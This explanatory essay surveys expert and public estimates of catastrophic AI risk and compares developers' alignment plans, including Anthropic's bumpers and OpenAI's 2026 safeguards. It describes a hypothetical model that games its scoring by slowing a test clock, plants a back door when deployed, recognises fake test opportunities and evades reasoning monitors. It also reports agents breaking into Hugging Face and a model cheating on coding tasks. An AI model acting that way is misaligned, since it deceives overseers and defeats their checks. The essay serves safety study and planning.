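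Researchers agree much more about safety research than about speed. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority was 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. AI Impacts includes work on bias and public policy in its definition of such research, so these figures don't measure support for alignment research specifically. In 2024, 34% of researchers said faster progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 29% chose the current speed and 34% chose slower progress. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

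Alignment isn't their biggest worry either. In the 2024 answers, 46% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals, compared with 83% who were that concerned about false information such as deepfakes.

### Panels and forecasters

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise. The panel estimated that 18 of the risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. AI with dangerous capabilities was rated highest, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4), and the panel put competition between developers or states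 at 16.6%. Five risks still exceeded 10% in the panel's estimates with practical safeguards.

These figures are high partly because the threshold for a catastrophe is low. It includes, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and one of the costliest hurricanes can cause losses that large. "Dangerous capabilities" covers deliberate misuse and accidents as well as misaligned AI. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the panel's 10% shortly after a 10% chance that AI kills everybody, which makes them look like estimates of the same thing. The panel's number is a strong reason for a developer to plan for serious accidents within five years, but it isn't evidence that alignment will be hard.

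In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, how likely AI was to cause mass deaths. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but their estimates remained far apart. Superforecasters have earned some trust on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has a track record of predicting extinction.

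In late spring 2026, the institute again asked experts, forecasters and the public about a catastrophe of that second size. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the best answer to whether AI will kill everybody is that nobody knows, and the second-best is "probably not", with odds that remain worryingly high.

Smaller surveys from late 2026 show no sign that experts are converging. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced AI, and 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years. In November the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before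 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, while others called the evidence very weak or refused to guess.

### Estimates from inside the companies

Hubinger's own estimate became famous in September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This is a much stronger claim than the researchers' median of 10%, because their question also covered disempowerment without extinction and, in its general form, had no time limit.

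Others with inside knowledge are at least as worried. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, conducted by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and called that absurdly high. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback. He now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", but the article gives no probability from him.

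These people have seen systems and internal data that most surveyed researchers have not, but they are an unusual group. Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety staff are over-represented. People who think the danger is negligible rarely join a safety team. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk, so people who think the danger is high but their work is useless tend to leave too.

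Money could bias the estimates in either direction. Critics quoted in Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* suspect that some warnings from AI companies are marketing, though Coxon gave up his job to issue his. A safety researcher who holds shares in their company has a reason to understate the danger. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her.

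Planners could easily mistake the frequent repetition of the 10% figure for confirmation. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC in September that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. He was endorsing a figure already in the news, so his answer adds little independent evidence.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' general extinction question to 241 language models. Their median answer was also 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among human researchers in 2023. In 18% of their explanations, the models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks they were probably repeating what people had written. If so, a developer that asks its own model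 how dangerous AI is will get a summary of the published debate with most of the disagreement removed.

### How far to trust the surveys

AI Impacts got no answer from about 85% of the researchers it reached in 2023 and 90% of those it invited in 2024. A commenter on its announcement of the 2023 results objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. If a tenth of those invited respond, and 51% of them put the risk at 10% or more, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on the views of those who didn't respond.

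Under the less extreme assumption that worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as the rest, the true share of worried researchers would be about 34%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 26%. Non-response could therefore have inflated this share considerably, but only a very large difference in response rates would mean that the worry is rare.

Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is. In 2023, authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited, which could have biased the results if senior people were much less worried. But 59% of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all participants. The figure was lower, 48%, among people with 20 years or more in their field. This check on seniority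 rules out one kind of bias, but it doesn't show whether worried people of every rank were more willing to answer.

The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could do every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Researchers whose answers to nearly the same question can differ by 56 years probably don't have precise probabilities of extinction either.

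AI Impacts also thinks its sample probably under-represents researchers at frontier developers, whose views matter most here, because those companies have been publishing less at the conferences from which it draws names. The researchers surveyed gave their answers well before agents from OpenAI broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, doubts that an outsider could learn much from the answers. A quarter of the December 2024 answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%, which he takes to mean that the field can't agree on anything.

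### What the public thinks

In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) adds that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

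YouGov's results don't show that the public is more pessimistic than the experts, because one person may use "somewhat likely" for a 10% risk and another for 60%. YouGov also didn't ask whether engineers could solve the problem. A person might expect loss of control because they think alignment is technically hopeless or because they think companies won't make the effort, and these beliefs would call for different remedies.

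The Pew Research Center's 2025 report is more useful because Pew asked the public and AI experts the same questions. 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. Similar shares of the public (59%) and the experts (55%) had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

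| Question | AI researchers or experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Is alignment harder than other problems in AI? (AI Impacts, 2023) | 57% say harder or much harder | No matching question |
| How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? (AI Impacts, 2023 and 2024) | Median 5%, then 10% | No match: YouGov asked for words, not a number |
| Should AI safety research get more priority? (AI Impacts, 2023 and 2024) | 70%, then 72% say yes | No matching question |
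| Would slower progress be best? (AI Impacts, 2023 and 2024) | 35%, then 34% say yes | No matching question |
| Will AI's effect on the US be positive? (Pew, 2025) | 56% say yes | 17% say yes |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies? (Pew, 2025) | 55% | 59% |
| Will AI become too advanced to control? (YouGov, 2025) | No matching question | 63% say likely |

Portfolio reports that in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel survey, the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts, so expecting faster progress doesn't explain the public's greater pessimism. Distrust of AI companies is a likelier cause, but it can't explain the whole gap, since the experts distrust them nearly as much.

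Polls have found strong public support for caution on AI. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 83% favoured regulating or slowing AI, and 65% wanted American companies to pace their work even without an agreement from China, according to NDTV. The 83% combines two policies, so it would include people who want safety testing but no slowdown. These results are not comparable with the 34% of researchers who preferred slower progress, because AI Impacts asked them to assume that any change of speed affected all projects equally.

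### Planning without an agreed number

The surveys give developers no good reason to assume the optimistic scenario. Only about one in eight researchers called alignment easier than other problems in AI, and some of the people closest to the strongest models are among the most worried. But the surveys don't establish the pessimistic scenario either, so it would be unwise to rely on a plan that works in only one scenario.

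A developer can't choose a plan from a single risk figure. Imagine two companies that both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. The first thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment is impossible and a 90% chance that it is easy. Doubling its safety work would achieve nothing in either case, so it should spend the money on finding out which case it is in, and stop if alignment is impossible. The second is sure that alignment is hard but solvable, and that doubling its safety work would cut the risk to 5%, so it should double that work. A real company doesn't know which of these views is right, so it needs both to investigate how hard alignment is and to do more safety work.

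In a 2023 document, Anthropic recommends acting as if the pessimistic scenario may be true until there is enough evidence against it. This is sensible because wrongly assuming the best may be catastrophic, while wrongly assuming the worst wastes time and money. That loss is more serious for a company with rivals close behind.

Low risk forecasts need particular care because they may assume that precautions will be taken. A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some forecasters are probably optimistic because they expect governments to restrict the technology. Dropping restrictions because of their optimism would remove the reason for it. Similarly, if outsiders put the risk at 1% because they assume developers will be careful, a developer can't cite the 1% as a reason to be less careful.

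### Who may accept the risk

Unlike most of these estimates, Shlegeris's 10–20% chance of an AI takeover is conditional on companies following his plan. When he published the talk describing the plan, he added that his attitude in it now seemed "way too blasé" and that he had lost sight of how terrible such a risk is.

He explained that 10–20% had felt low because his own estimate had once been much higher. He also often argued with people who were more pessimistic than he was, so he got used to defending the plan's chances. And he saw his job as making the best of whatever situation developers were in, while other people worked on keeping them out of it. He noticed the mistake through conversations with Ryan Greenblatt and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR. Safety staff inside companies face the same pressures, and can make the same mistake even if their estimates are correct.

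Shlegeris also thought that the benefits of AI, though potentially massive, were not large enough to justify taking such a risk to get them a decade sooner. Rough arithmetic supports him if a takeover would kill everyone. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people is 800 million deaths in expectation. About 60 million people die each year, so even an AI that ended death completely would save about 600 million lives by arriving ten years early. The expected loss would be far larger if future generations were counted, and smaller if a takeover left most people alive.

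Even if the calculation had come out the other way, a company would not have been entitled to act on it for everyone else. A surgeon may know better than anyone that an operation carries a 10% risk of death, but only the patient can agree to it. The people exposed to the risks of AI are mostly not the ones deciding how much risk to take. Saeri and colleagues' panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to these risks, and put the main responsibility for managing them on developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies.

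A developer can argue that rivals will impose the risk anyway. If its system lowers the total risk, this is a serious reason to go ahead, but it doesn't mean the public has consented to the remaining risk. Shlegeris thought his plan made sense only for developers already in exceptionally dire circumstances, and that even they should put much of their effort into finding an alternative. He suggested that people worried about takeover should perhaps aim for enough coordination to bring the total risk down to about 1%. Shlegeris also thought plans like his were probably not robust enough to meet the safety standards for companies that Barnes was working on.

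## The technical plan a developer would follow by default

In his 2023 talk, Shlegeris described two versions of a default plan, meaning what a developer would do to align a powerful model if it had to start now with the methods it has. Version 0 is roughly what a company would do if it only wanted a profitable product. Version 1 adds the most obvious fixes, and most plans that companies and researchers have published resemble it.

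To see how both versions work, suppose Magma wants Alex to write the software that decides which jobs run on which computers in its data centre. The task suits a model because Magma can measure how quickly the jobs finish, but handing it over is risky because the software would give Alex some influence over the machines it runs on.

### Version 0

Version 0 begins with the cheapest training that makes a model capable. Magma trains the model to predict the next piece of text across much of the internet. Text is plentiful, and a model that predicts it well has to learn a lot about the world, including how to program. The cheapest training task is rarely the one a developer cares about, so Magma then trains the model on the work it wants done. It shows the model good scheduling software that people have written, asks it to write its own, and has people and automatic tests judge the results.

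Suppose Alex's software passes every test, Magma installs it, and the result is a disaster. Shlegeris thinks there are basically two possible reasons.

Alex may have fooled its judges. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky 2022) gives the example of an AI whose code seems to work but secretly corrupts the test environment, so that the code appears to perform better than it does. Alex's software might slow down the clock that times the jobs. The judges would reward the apparently excellent result, and training would make Alex more inclined to look for such tricks. Shlegeris's general condition for this failure is that the model knows something about the results of its actions that the judges don't know when they score it.

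Or the judges may have been right about all the work they saw, but Alex may have behaved differently once it had power. Karnofsky has called this the King Lear problem, after the king who gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him and learns too late what they are like. Alex could write honest software throughout training and add a hidden route to the internet only when Magma is about to deploy the software. More accurate scoring wouldn't prevent this, because nothing was wrong with the work Magma scored.

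### Version 1

Magma can make its judges harder to fool by giving them AI assistants. Another copy of Alex, or an older model that Magma trusts more, reads the scheduling software and lists anything suspicious. A person who would never have thought to check the clock can understand the problem once an assistant points to the right line.

Karnofsky lists other ways Magma could judge more accurately. It could split the software into small pieces and judge each one separately. It could have one AI argue that the software is safe and another argue that it isn't, then have a person or a third AI decide. If researchers learn to read a model's internal state, Magma could also reward the model for being honest and not just for sounding honest.

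He also suggests especially large penalties for misbehaviour that is hardest to detect. Suppose tampering with the clock gains Alex 1 point unless Magma catches it, which happens with probability q. Tampering then lowers Alex's score on average if the penalty is above (1 − q)/q points. That threshold is 1 point if Magma catches half of all attempts, 9 points if it catches a tenth and 99 points if it catches a hundredth, and no penalty is large enough if Magma never catches the tampering.

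Nobody has proved that AI assistants make judging reliable. Magma trained the assistants much as it trained Alex, so they may share Alex's faults, and copies of one model might hide each other's misbehavior. If an honest assistant reports a back door and Alex replies that the code is a harmless debugging tool, someone who can't follow the code may still have to decide which of them to believe.

For the King Lear problem, Shlegeris suggests a test that Lear could have run himself. Lear could have announced that he had handed over the kingdom, secretly kept control for a week and watched how his daughters behaved. Magma can do this far more thoroughly, because Alex is a program and Magma controls everything it sees. Magma can build a fake data centre with an unguarded internet connection, tell Alex that its software goes live tonight and read what Alex writes. It can repeat this thousands of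 times with different details, each time using a copy of Alex that has no memory of the last attempt. If Alex misbehaves in these tests, Magma can train it against that behaviour.

A scheming model can pass these tests by recognising the fake opportunities, and recognising a fake is easier than building a convincing one. Suppose Magma builds 99 fake opportunities for every real one. If Alex can't tell them apart, each opportunity has a 1% chance of being real, and a patient schemer would leave it alone. If Alex recognises nine fakes in ten, about ten convincing ones remain for each real opportunity, and the chance rises to 9%. If it recognises 99 in 100, the chance is about 50%. Magma therefore has to measure how often Alex notices that it is being tested in order to interpret a good result.

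Shlegeris also thinks developers underrate whistle-blowing. Magma would plant subtle security holes in software and reward Alex for reporting them. It would also stage situations in which another copy of Alex had taken several steps toward seizing control, and reward Alex for reporting that copy. A plot would be fragile if it needed thousands of copies to stay silent. But this training could also fail if Alex learned to distinguish the holes Magma planted from those left by its own copies.

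Finally, Magma would check the most dangerous decisions more closely. For example, it could let Alex's software choose which job runs at three o'clock but have an engineer read any change to the network's permissions. These checks would limit the damage Alex could do, whatever its aims, as long as Magma knows which decisions are dangerous. More generally, developers can contain and monitor a model as if it were untrustworthy, so that it does useful work with little opportunity to cause serious harm.

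All these measures depend on facts about a particular model that nobody can work out in advance, so none of them carries a guarantee.

### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* explains in detail what to do when a test shows the model misbehaving, which version 1 leaves mostly open. The name refers to the bumpers along a bowling alley's gutters, which keep a beginner's badly aimed ball on course. The developer accepts that its training may go wrong and concentrates on detecting and correcting the problem.

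The developer starts with a model trained on internet text and trains it further to be helpful, honest and harmless, using current methods. At several points during this training, the developer audits the model in many ways at once. For example, researchers may examine the model's internal workings, or prompt it outside its usual role as an assistant. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, change it and try again. Once the audits stop finding problems, the developer releases the model gradually and keeps monitoring it. If a serious warning sign appears after release, the developer again looks for the cause.

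Suppose an audit catches Alex tampering with the clock. Magma's engineers test saved copies of Alex from different stages of training and find that the tampering began with a batch of exercises in which the model could edit the scoring program. They fix the exercises, go back to the copy saved just before that batch and train again from there, because if they only penalised the tampering, Alex might learn to hide it better. Similarly, when Anthropic tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found signs that the model was cheating on coding tasks, and it partly fixed the problem by adjusting the training.

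The method depends most on Anthropic's premise that if an early human-level AI is misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time. Anthropic also assumes that ordinary training often works but sometimes fails, and that no theory will soon be able to predict which attempts will succeed. As evidence for the first premise, it cites an auditing trial in which several independent methods revealed important facts about a model that ordinary tests didn't show. It adds that it has seen essentially no naturally misaligned model that clearly would have escaped thorough testing. This second piece of evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nobody would know that a model was misaligned if it had evaded every test.

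Repeating the cycle also makes passing the tests weaker evidence of alignment. If Magma keeps retraining until a model passes, it may select a model that is good at passing rather than one that is aligned. Let p be the chance that one training attempt produces an aligned model, and m the chance that the audits miss a misaligned one. If aligned models always pass, the share of passing models that are misaligned is (1 − p)m / (p + (1 − p)m). With m at 1%, this share is about 1% when half of all attempts produce an aligned model, but about 50% when only one in a hundred does. Magma would typically need about two attempts to get a pass in the first case and about fifty in the second. A model that passes the same tests on the fiftieth attempt therefore deserves much less trust than one that passes on the second.

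This sum assumes that m stays fixed, but in practice m may rise because each repair removes only the faults that the audits can detect. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the bumpers it lists might be able to repeat the cycle thousands of times without seriously weakening them. With only two or three bumpers and some bad luck, a handful of repetitions could be too many. If attempts keep failing in the same way, Anthropic would change plans and try to explain why alignment looks intractable, but it doesn't say how many failures this would take.

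A developer can test its bumpers by having researchers who know all about them build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past them. If the model gets through, the bumpers need work. The developer learns less if the model is caught, because a model could be misaligned in many ways that the researchers didn't try.

Cost also limits rewinding, which may mean throwing away much of an expensive training run. Anthropic accepts that the method works only if competition leaves enough time for it. If each new attempt took three weeks, a two-month lead would leave time for only two.

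### How the published plans compare

Karnofsky's 2022 nearcast covers an especially wide range of methods. He wants Magma to train for four properties together, because he sees no path that reliably produces any of them. The AI should pursue what people would want if they fully understood what it was doing, answer straightforward questions honestly, let people correct it or shut it down, and make its reasoning understandable. If Magma wanted a cheaper solar panel, a model with this last property would teach engineers the principles behind the design instead of just sending the factory unexplained instructions that happened to work.

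Sam Bowman's checklist (2024) covers a longer period. Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, expects the required standard of alignment to rise steeply. He thinks the first AI able to do any remote job can be slightly misaligned, because people won't trust it with the most important decisions and will probably catch its misbehaviour before it becomes a global catastrophe. But in his view, before anyone uses AI far beyond human ability, developers must have "fully, perfectly" solved alignment or an almost equally hard problem, such as making AI reliably accept correction. He expects to rely largely on AI systems to do the research this requires.

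In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asks what to tell a company that expects its AI to match human researchers by 2027 and won't accept more than three months of delay. He divides his answer into two layers. The first, which he considers essential, contains readable AI reasoning, close monitoring, containment, research on scheming, good tests and strong security. The second contains better alignment training, basic research, openness about the company's safety reasoning and a culture that puts safety first. He puts basic research in the second layer because he doubts it will produce a breakthrough in time.

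Google DeepMind's approach, published in April 2025, has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to build an aligned model by helping people judge work they couldn't assess alone and by training the model to behave well in unusual situations. The second, in case the first fails, is to monitor the model and restrict its access. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes a separate DeepMind rule that company councils review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold.

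OpenAI published the most recent of these plans, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November 2026. The company divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by its own staff and release to outsiders, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

| Plan | Training | Testing | If a test fails | Help from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Reward good behaviour as accurately as possible | Search for situations that provoke misbehaviour | Improve the methods and argue for slowing AI development generally | AI systems check each other and may take over much alignment work |
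| Bowman | Help people supervise work they can't easily judge | Stress-test safeguards with deliberately misaligned models | Be ready to pause development or withdraw a model | AI researchers do much of the later work |
| Hobbhahn | Use present methods and keep reasoning readable | Test for scheming and study real use | Ignore, retrain or discard, with conditions still to be settled | The first strong AI works mainly on safety research |
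| Anthropic's bumpers | Use present methods | Audit in many ways during training | Find the cause, rewind and retrain | Human-level AI helps to align stronger systems |
| Google DeepMind | Assist human judges and train for unusual situations | Build an argument for safety from several kinds of evidence | Company councils review a response plan | AI helps people judge AI |
| OpenAI | Train without live internet access | Review safety at each stage | Pause training or hold the model back | Strong models try to break containment |

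All six plans combine several methods that already exist in some form. They allow for some methods failing by using others that can catch what those miss. All six use AI to check AI, and none requires a theory that would prove a model safe.

The plans differ most in what the developer does after a failed test. Under the bumpers method, the developer mainly traces the fault and repairs it, though Anthropic also wants developers to share what they learn with other companies and governments. Karnofsky thinks that if thorough audits find problems, Magma should probably conclude that its methods aren't good enough and warn others. If an audit caught Alex tampering with the clock, Magma might repair its exercises and carry on, or it might publish the finding as a reason for everyone to slow down. The first option will be easier for a company with a rival two months behind.

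They also differ over who should get to use the model. Bowman doesn't want safeguards that need so much expert attention that the public could never use the model, partly because Anthropic has to stay in business. In Hobbhahn's scenario, the most advanced models are closed to the public and mostly do safety research. Keeping them closed is probably safer, but it would be hard for a company that pays for its computers by selling access to its best model.

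### Which steps were in use in 2026

OpenAI published several accounts of its safety practice after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. These accounts show that much of version 1 is now routine for at least one frontier developer, though they are self-reported.

Better scoring is one example. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that in August OpenAI was adding controls to its training to discourage deception, attempts to get round safeguards, and reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a route the developer didn't intend. Alex's trick with the clock would be reward hacking. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that OpenAI proposed in September for this kind of training. The guidelines recommend that developers use both AI agents and people to clean up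 the training tasks, and penalise models that exploit flaws in them. They also recommend tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, and blocking further progress when this passes a set limit. OpenAI may not yet do all of this itself.

AI also helps monitor AI models. Infosecurity Magazine describes an OpenAI system in which simple classifiers flag suspicious activity and pass it to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI designed it to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The September guidelines also call for a monitor that can pause a training run automatically, which makes sense because a fast agent can do a lot in that time.

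By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access and having its strongest models try to break out. It was monitoring all internal use of models with tools, and had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a particular training run or release is acceptably safe. Seven weeks earlier, it had called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, so either it made quick progress or its first safety cases are modest.

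OpenAI relies most on containment during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. As the model gains access to more of the world, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and on controls on the wider system. This order is sensible, but it doesn't solve the King Lear problem, because OpenAI still has to use a model's behaviour in confinement to judge how it will behave with more freedom.

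### Reading the model's reasoning

Monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act, looks less dependable than it did when most of these plans were written. If Alex writes that slowing the clock would raise its score, a monitor can catch the trick before anyone installs the software. The monitor might even catch a scheming model that behaves perfectly, which no test of behaviour alone can do.

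This works only if the text reflects the model's reasons for acting. The September guidelines therefore say that automated graders shouldn't see the reasoning. If Magma penalised Alex for writing about the clock, Alex might learn to tamper with the clock without mentioning it.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which some customers received in September 2026, is harder to monitor in this way. Its system card, the safety document released with the model, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. *Astra is hard to monitor*, which quotes the card, explains that monitorability here means how much incriminating information the model's written reasoning contains when it misbehaves. OpenAI measured this both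 in ordinary conditions and when the model had been given a reason to evade the monitor.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* gives some reasons to be less worried. The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. But a drop in violations is harder to interpret when a model also reveals less about its reasons, because a scheming model would show both changes, and so would an honest model that had become more concise.

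Astra's design may make the problem worse in later models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more work internally before writing anything down. The safety experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. They weren't necessarily claiming that it had already made Astra harder to monitor.

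That would undermine two of the published plans. Hobbhahn makes monitoring the main defence only while models' reasoning stays readable, and would otherwise rely mainly on containment that doesn't require readable reasoning. Anthropic is confident in its bumpers partly because it expects that models won't become able to do much more reasoning internally than they could when it wrote its plan. If a model can plan without writing out its reasoning, researchers have fewer chances to detect what it intends, though they could still examine its internal workings.

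OpenAI knew that this safeguard might not last. In 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues co-wrote a paper describing readable reasoning as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI goes no further, others might, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

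A standard would help because readable reasoning can carry an alignment tax. Hobbhahn thinks developers should be willing to pay twice as much to make a model's reasoning easier to understand in ordinary uses, and up to five times as much where the stakes are high. A company that doubled its costs on its own would lose customers to its rivals, but none would be at a disadvantage if they all did so.

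### Whether the plans are too thin

Hobbhahn finds both Karnofsky's and Bowman's lists insufficient for the size of the stakes, though he accepts that neither was meant as an extensive plan. He criticizes his own plan just as strongly, comparing it to adding brakes to a car without considering seatbelts or airbags. He also notes that it may be inconsistent, because a company that refuses to wait more than three months may not make sacrifices for readable reasoning either. He thinks the connection between the methods and the danger is missing. A proper plan would state where the risk comes from, how much of it the company will accept, what it will spend on safety and how much each measure should reduce the risk. It would also show that the measures don't all fail in the same circumstances.

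Bowman describes his checklist as his own view, not a commitment by Anthropic, and says that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. That is reasonable for an essay, but it means readers can't learn Anthropic's actual plan from the checklist. Hobbhahn proposes that companies publish detailed plans, with the secrets removed, so that outsiders can find the mistakes.

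One of Shlegeris's collaborators, commenting on Bowman's checklist, argues that it requires the strongest security too late, because a hostile state will want to steal AI once it can make research more than five times as productive, and a thief can remove every safeguard. The collaborator also asks what final situation the plan is supposed to reach, and complains that Bowman calls for a perfect solution to alignment without listing any concrete research that might produce one. Bowman deliberately leaves the last stage of his checklist empty. He hopes that institutions with democratic legitimacy will be making the important decisions by then, but he doesn't explain how that would happen.

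Other companies and governments are also mostly missing from these technical plans. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay notes that it assumes governments won't react in time, and suggests planning to persuade them instead. *Discussing how to align transformative AI*, a reply to Karnofsky, predicts that many of his methods will fail and suggests that the leading companies agree to deploy whichever company's AI is best aligned. Magma might then hold back a fairly well-aligned model because a rival's was better. Such an agreement would remove much of the reason to hurry, but the companies would need a way to compare alignment that they all trusted.

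Anthropic replies most directly to the charge that trial and error is too weak a basis for safety. It agrees that the method gives up on highly confident arguments, but says that a deep science of alignment is unlikely to arrive in time, and that building and testing bumpers is probably the easiest way to reach whatever level of confidence is possible in the next few years. If that is right, developers have a good reason to fund bumpers before theory. That level of confidence may still not be enough to justify releasing the model, and Anthropic explicitly leaves that question open.

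Bowman's checklist includes a useful test for any such plan, which he calls the LeCun Test after the AI researcher Yann LeCun. A plan passes if another company that adopted it would behave safely, or at least fail in a way that was obvious to outsiders, even with someone in charge who thinks worries about advanced AI are mostly nonsense. Version 1 would do badly, because it leaves every threshold to the people applying it. The bumpers method has a similar weakness. Anthropic would react to a warning sign when well-informed experts come to think the model is less aligned than expected, or see a real chance that it is severely misaligned, and it says these judgements must take account of competition. A sceptic in charge could choose experts who are not easily worried and cite a rival's progress as a reason to carry on.

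## Finding where the plan is likely to fail

A plan can also fail because one of its assumptions is false, even if everyone applies it sincerely. A developer can look for such weak points before relying on the plan, and the natural first step is to list the conditions the plan depends on.

### Eight conditions in Google DeepMind's plan

Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, makes such a list for the plan that Google DeepMind published in April 2025, which he considered the best from any frontier developer. He calls a plan "depth-first" if it follows a single path to safe AI, so that one false assumption along the way can ruin it. He finds eight conditions:

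1. AI capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, with no unexpectedly large jumps.
2. Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
3. Google or somebody else can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests bring out a model's dangerous capabilities if it has any.
5. Google can align the AI that helps it align later systems, or can easily spot that AI's misalignment, or can use it safely without aligning it.
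6. Google will spend enough computing power on speeding up alignment research instead of on something more profitable.
7. An AI useful enough to solve alignment doesn't threaten humanity's existence.
8. An AI short of superintelligence can, in principle, solve alignment.

Dickens says the plan depends on many more conditions than these. He wrote the essay soon after the plan came out and isn't sure how well it describes companies' current plans. The two conditions about recognising dangerous capabilities apply beyond Google. According to *All the labs AI safety plans*, Anthropic and OpenAI also promise to test for such capabilities and add safeguards when they find them.

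Google's own paper supports much of the list but changes some of it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that capability won't jump relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go into it. This assumption still allows for an unpredictable pace. If AI systems start doing the research, that effort could grow enormously, and years of progress could take months. As evidence for the assumption, the paper says that models almost never go from guessing to over 90% correct on a task in one round of scaling, and that scores on broad benchmarks are fairly predictable.

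thezvi accepts in *On Google's Safety Plan* that a company should plan mostly for gradual progress, but he wants some plan for a sudden jump too. He describes Google's present answer as pushing a "big red alarm button". The company would still have to settle in advance who may push it, when, and what happens next, because there would be little time and strong pressure not to push it.

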